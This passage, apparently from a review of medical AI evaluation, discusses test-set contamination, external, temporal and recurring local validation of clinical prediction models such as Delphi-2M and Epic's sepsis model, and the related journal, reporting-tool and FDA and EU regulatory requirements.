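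Some researchers deliberately allow the same patients to appear in both the pretraining and test data. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), the pretraining data may include a test patient's earlier hospital records, though none from after the pretraining cut-off. The paper defends this as realistic because a hospital will use the model on returning patients, but the score may overstate how well the model would perform at a hospital where every patient is new to it.

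*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) split pathology slides into training and test sets that share no patients or source hospitals. This works only for models trained on the new split. To test models that others had already published, it used two separate collections that share no patients or hospitals with the training sets that Zhang and colleagues had audited.

Experts can also write new cases. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* used 500. Invented cases may be tidier than real ones, and once researchers publish them, later models can learn from them. Rewording old questions is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because the new wording may also change the difficulty. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), scores fell on altered questions, but the size of the drops didn't match the measured contamination.

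### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

A model can be tested on health records from another country, because those patients almost certainly weren't in its pretraining data. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested Delphi-2M this way in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Delphi-2M works like a language model, but on sequences of diagnoses instead of words. It uses a person's past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and applied it unchanged to Danish registry data.

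| Test data | People | Mean AUROC across diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Other UK Biobank participants | 100,639 | 0.76 |
| UK Biobank, July 2020 to July 2022 | 471,057 | 0.69 |
| Danish registries, 1978 to 2018 | 1.93 million | 0.67 |

The 0.76 is a poor baseline for Denmark because the researchers had also used those participants to choose the model's settings, and many of the predictions came shortly before a diagnosis, when related illness was already on record. For predictions made ten years ahead, the average was 0.70.

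Shmatko and colleagues compare the Danish result with the 0.69 from the later British period, which is only 0.02 higher. About four-fifths of the people in that British test had also been in the training data, although their new diagnoses had not. The difference therefore reflects a change of country, period and people, since the model had never learned from the Danish patients. Such a small loss is good evidence that the model's ranking of risks carries over to Denmark.

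The absolute rates are less certain. UK Biobank participants are healthier and wealthier than the general population, and people who died before recruitment are missing from the data. The model also learned patterns created by how the data were collected. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times as high for people who had any other hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some reflects gaps in the British records that may not exist in another country's data.

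### Moving a record model between hospitals

Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, tested CLMBR-T-base, a model pretrained on records from Stanford in California, on data from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The model turns a patient's record into 768 numbers. They trained predictors of length of stay on those numbers and split the Italian data by patient. The best predictor explained 70.5% of the variation in the logarithm of length of stay.

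The results were much weaker within departments. The model explained 33% of the variation in rehabilitation and 16% in oncology, while simple counts of each patient's medical codes explained 36% and 17%. Rehabilitation patients typically stayed 22 days and surgical patients 2 days, so much of the overall score may come from telling departments apart.

The researchers also had to translate Italian codes into codes the model could process. This worked for 98% of diagnosis codes but only 36% of drug codes, so the model received little information about treatment. Because they trained the final predictor in Pavia, the study shows that the pretrained part was usable there, but it doesn't show whether a finished American predictor would have worked.

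*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which the researchers applied their whole model to two outside datasets without retraining it. The model had been trained with German diagnosis codes. Its median AUROC across complications was 0.740 on the original data, and its performance was lower overall on the outside data. Predictions of kidney disease were among those that transferred best, with an AUROC of 0.694 in MIMIC-IV and 0.668 in a group of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer.

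### When the vendor updates the model

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundation models for electronic health records* that many health systems lack the data and resources to adapt a model. These health systems may instead use a vendor's model as supplied. Any test on their own patients is an external validation if the vendor never trained the model on those patients. But the results apply only to the version tested. For example, studies of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model could not show how version 2 would perform.

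Epic gave its new version a number, but other changes are harder to notice. Nananukul and Kejriwal, who warn that companies update hosted models without announcing it, recorded the exact model name, settings and time of every request. They present their results as describing the models available on those dates.

A hospital can keep a set of past cases and run each new version of a model on it. Suppose the old version gets 340 of 400 cases right and the new one gets 332. If both are right or both are wrong on 360 cases, the comparison depends on the other 40, of which the old version gets 24 right and the new one gets 16. With 40 disagreements, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 12 cases, so the drop of 8 is not clear evidence that the new version is worse.

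The stored cases must also stay out of the vendor's training data, or a later version could score higher just because it was trained on them. Even then, they only test the new version on past patients, so the hospital also needs recent cases to measure how it performs under current care.

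## Which test should be required before a model is used?

The tests described so far measure different things, so someone has to decide which results are good enough. A journal editor decides whether to publish a model, a regulator decides whether a company may sell it, and a hospital decides whether to use it on its patients. People who disagree about compulsory testing often have different decisions in mind.

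### Should journals insist on external validation?

Some journals won't publish a new model unless the paper reports an external validation. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in a critical review of machine learning in health informatics, stress such tests because of growing doubts about whether results hold up in other health care settings. A practical argument for the rule is that an editor can make the developers run the test only before publication, and most models never get one. In the review of 127 new risk models mentioned earlier, only 32 had been through an external test.

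Collins and colleagues call the journals' stance "outdated and misinformed". They argue that it leads researchers to use whatever outside data they can get, however small or unrepresentative, or to relabel a split of their own data as external. They would prefer that developers use all the data and rely on resampling or internal-external cross-validation. External validation would come in later studies, preferably by independent researchers, with one for each population in which someone wants to use the model.

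Van Calster and colleagues add that the rule may lead to selective reporting, because developers need only one good result. If a model's AUROC ranges from 0.70 to 0.84 across six hospitals, its developers can satisfy the journal by reporting only the 0.84.

There is also no sensible pass mark. Some papers call a model validated because its AUROC is above 0.7 or 0.8, or because the confidence interval in the new data includes the original score. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for either criterion. The second is easier to meet in a small study, because the confidence interval is wider. With nine deaths in the test set, the interval in the earlier trauma example ran from 0.62 to 0.98, which would include almost any score the developers had published.

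Collins and colleagues' position depends on later studies that may come too late or not at all. They acknowledge that such studies are rare, that journals show little interest in them, and that developers may not publish bad results. In one of their own examples, two researchers independently tested the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and stroke, while Britain's guideline body was recommending it. The researchers found that its predicted risks were systematically wrong and that it had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use.

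Collins and colleagues argue convincingly against a rule for publication, but their objections don't justify using a model on patients before testing it on the population it is meant for. A paper that reports careful resampling and says the model isn't ready for use does little harm.

### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, focus on the hospital's decision. They want every hospital to test a model before switching it on and to keep testing it afterwards:

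1. Run the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Run a silent test on current patients.
3. Fine-tune it on the data from the silent period.
4. Switch it on, monitor it, and retest and update it regularly.

They borrow this routine from the software industry, where engineers continuously monitor and update models in use. Their main argument is about predictors that reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is, such as whether a doctor has ordered a certain test. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those places.

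A hospital with no suitable records should begin with a silent pilot rather than rely on an external validation in a similar population. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, argues that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. It also says that external validation "may not even be necessary".

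That last claim goes too far. A hospital that tests a model it has bought is running an external validation, so the proposal would mean many more external validations. A study at several outside hospitals is still useful because it can expose a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each take months to find the same fault. Van Calster and colleagues recommend both kinds of test, and they point out that even good results from dozens of places don't guarantee that a model will work in the next one.

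Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a hospital tests its model every three months for five years, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A hospital that retunes the model after every alarm will sometimes fit it to noise.

Successful treatment causes a more dangerous error, because it makes the model appear to overestimate risk. Retuning would then lower the predicted risk for patients like those whom treatment saved, and staff might stop treating such patients. The hospital therefore has to account for treatment before it retunes the model.

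Past failures suggest that no single test is enough. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, give several examples:

- IBM tested Watson for Oncology on narrow, hand-picked cases from one institution. A test on ordinary patients elsewhere might have exposed its limits.
- Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate on old images but ran into trouble with the conditions in which clinics took new ones. A local pilot could have revealed this.
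- Software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel improved detection in earlier tests. In a randomised trial in community practice, it did not help doctors find more of the growths that matter, and it made the procedure longer. No test of accuracy could have shown this.

Hospitals may keep using a model after a bad result is published. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of its sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the University of Michigan reported the model's low accuracy.

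### Who pays, and are there enough patients?

Youssef and colleagues don't estimate what local testing would cost or say who should pay. Much of the cost is the staff time needed to extract the records, match them to the model's predictors and establish which patients had the outcome. This work takes a small hospital almost as long as a large one. A vendor could do it, but would be testing its own product.

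The vendor could instead supply the software and a fixed protocol, and the hospital could run the test and keep the results. Wong and colleagues' study shows that something similar is feasible, because its four health systems each analysed their own patients and pooled only the results. Hospitals in the same system can also share the work, and the organisations that used version 2 of the sepsis model ran about eight hospitals each.

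Whether a hospital has enough patients depends on the outcome. MetroHealth, one of the four systems, recorded 1,850 usable sepsis cases in just under 13 months, or about 146 a month. A hospital with a tenth as many cases would need about seven months to reach the usual minimum of 100 and 14 months to reach 200, while the small trauma centre would need decades.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that helps show whether a central study at many hospitals can replace the local test. It tested a model that predicts death from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65, so the model predicted far too many deaths on average.

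Suppose a small hospital tests the same model on 50 patients, 10 of whom die, and happens to get exactly those two averages. The formulas from earlier sections give its confidence intervals:

| | Central study: 95% prediction interval for a new place | Local test: 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63–0.87 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.23–1.89 | 0.37–1.13 |

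The central study is more informative about the AUROC than the hospital's own 50 patients. But the overall level of risk varied so much from place to place that the local test is more informative about it, even with only 10 deaths. A small hospital can therefore reasonably rely on a large central study for how well a model ranks patients, as long as the study included similar hospitals. It should still count its own outcomes to check whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

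### What reporting and appraisal tools require

Researchers who follow the TRIPOD+AI statement must report where their data came from, when the patients entered the study, and how many centres took part and where. They must also explain how they divided the data, how the development and test patients differed, and how they handled any variation in performance between hospitals. The statement says that it covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. None of its 27 main checklist items requires a particular test, so a paper that reports a single random split of 200 patients could comply fully.

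Judging the quality of the test is the purpose of a companion tool. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, give reviewers 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions about testing include these:

- Did the researchers avoid relying only on apparent performance?
- Was the sample reasonably large?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage?
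- If they used resampling, did they repeat every step of model building?
- Were the predictors available at the moment when staff would use the model?

Reviewers may rate a study with no external validation as having a low risk of bias if the researchers developed the model on a large dataset, used some form of internal validation, and had no serious problems with their patients, predictors or outcome. Reviewers judge *applicability* separately, by asking whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. A low risk of bias therefore means that the reported score is probably right for the patients studied, who may be very different from those at the reader's hospital.

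Both tools fit Collins and colleagues' position better than they fit the journals' rule. Gary Collins, Karel Moons and Ben Van Calster helped write both, so the tools are not independent support for that position.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including some software. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what companies should submit. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal commentary, the draft says companies should test performance on data from sites that did not supply the training data. This recommendation is stricter than anything in TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI.

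In the draft, FDA also wants the label to give the sources, study sites and sample size of both the development and the test data. The label should also report performance with confidence intervals, and generally break it down by patient group, geographic site and type of equipment as well. The list doesn't include the dates of the data, and a hospital would need those dates to judge whether the test reflects current care.

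These are recommendations, and FDA's website still marked the document as a draft in July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on its lower-priority B-list.

Another FDA document, which is final, affects local tuning. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its device. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Such a plan could cover retuning at each hospital, but the original test results would not fully describe each retuned version.

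The European Union's AI Act sets broader rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system. The Act uses "validation data" in the machine learning sense and "testing data" for an independent evaluation before sale. It does not require test patients to come from other hospitals or a later period. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

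Public documents often don't show how companies tested their devices. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that FDA had authorised. For 93 of them, the public summary reported no test at more than one site, and 126 had only retrospective tests, on data that already existed. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 521 authorised devices and found published clinical validation for just over half. Of the 521, 148 had been tested prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. Some companies may have given FDA results that they didn't make public, but hospitals can't use those results.

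### Choosing a test for three different uses

Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict which patients on its own wards will need intensive care. It has records of 12,000 admissions over six years, and 600 of these patients needed intensive care. No other hospital will use the model, so the hospital would learn little from external validation. A rolling temporal evaluation is a better choice. If the first model is trained on the first three years of data, three years remain for testing, each with about 100 patients who needed intensive care. Ideally, someone outside the team withholds the last year's outcomes from the team until the model is final.

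The researchers then refit the model on all six years and run it silently for three months. About 25 patients will need intensive care in that time, which is enough to measure the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within a factor of about 1.5 and to notice a broken data feed, but not to detect a small fall in AUROC. After switching the model on, the hospital can retest it once a year, with about 100 new cases each time.

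A company that sells a model to many hospitals has to show how much its performance varies between them. It should develop the model on data from many hospitals, holding out each in turn, then freeze it and test it at hospitals that supplied no development data. The test hospitals should resemble its customers, including small hospitals and those with different record systems. In the earlier trauma example, results from six hospitals predicted the AUROC at a new one to within 0.13. With 20 hospitals and the same variation, the margin would be about 0.09, and adding more hospitals would barely reduce it because performance differs from one hospital to another.

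The company should pay for this study, since it profits from every sale, and should publish the result for each site. If it plans to tune the model at every hospital, the study should do the same, tuning on each hospital's earlier patients and testing on its later ones. Each buyer should then run the model silently. A large hospital can repeat all the measurements, while a small one can concentrate on the overall level of risk and whether its data reach the model correctly. The company should repeat the central study for every major new version.

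The choice is hardest for a rare disease. Suppose five hospitals have 300 patients between them, 60 of whom relapsed. A random 30% test set would contain 18 relapses, and an AUROC of 0.80 would have a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.93. Testing on one whole hospital would be even less precise, with about 12 relapses. Researchers should therefore use all 300 patients to build a simple model, with a few predictors chosen from earlier research, and use the bootstrap to correct its performance for optimism. They can also hold out each hospital in turn, but with so few relapses this would reveal only very large differences between hospitals.

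In this case, a journal should require the researchers to publish the full model so that others can test it, rather than demand an external validation that would make the model worse and produce an almost meaningless score. At the same relapse rate, a test with 100 relapses would need 500 new patients, which probably means an international registry and several years of waiting. In the meantime, it is reasonable for doctors to use the model to schedule extra check-ups if everyone treats the predicted risks as rough, but it is not reasonable to use it to withhold a treatment that might prevent a relapse.
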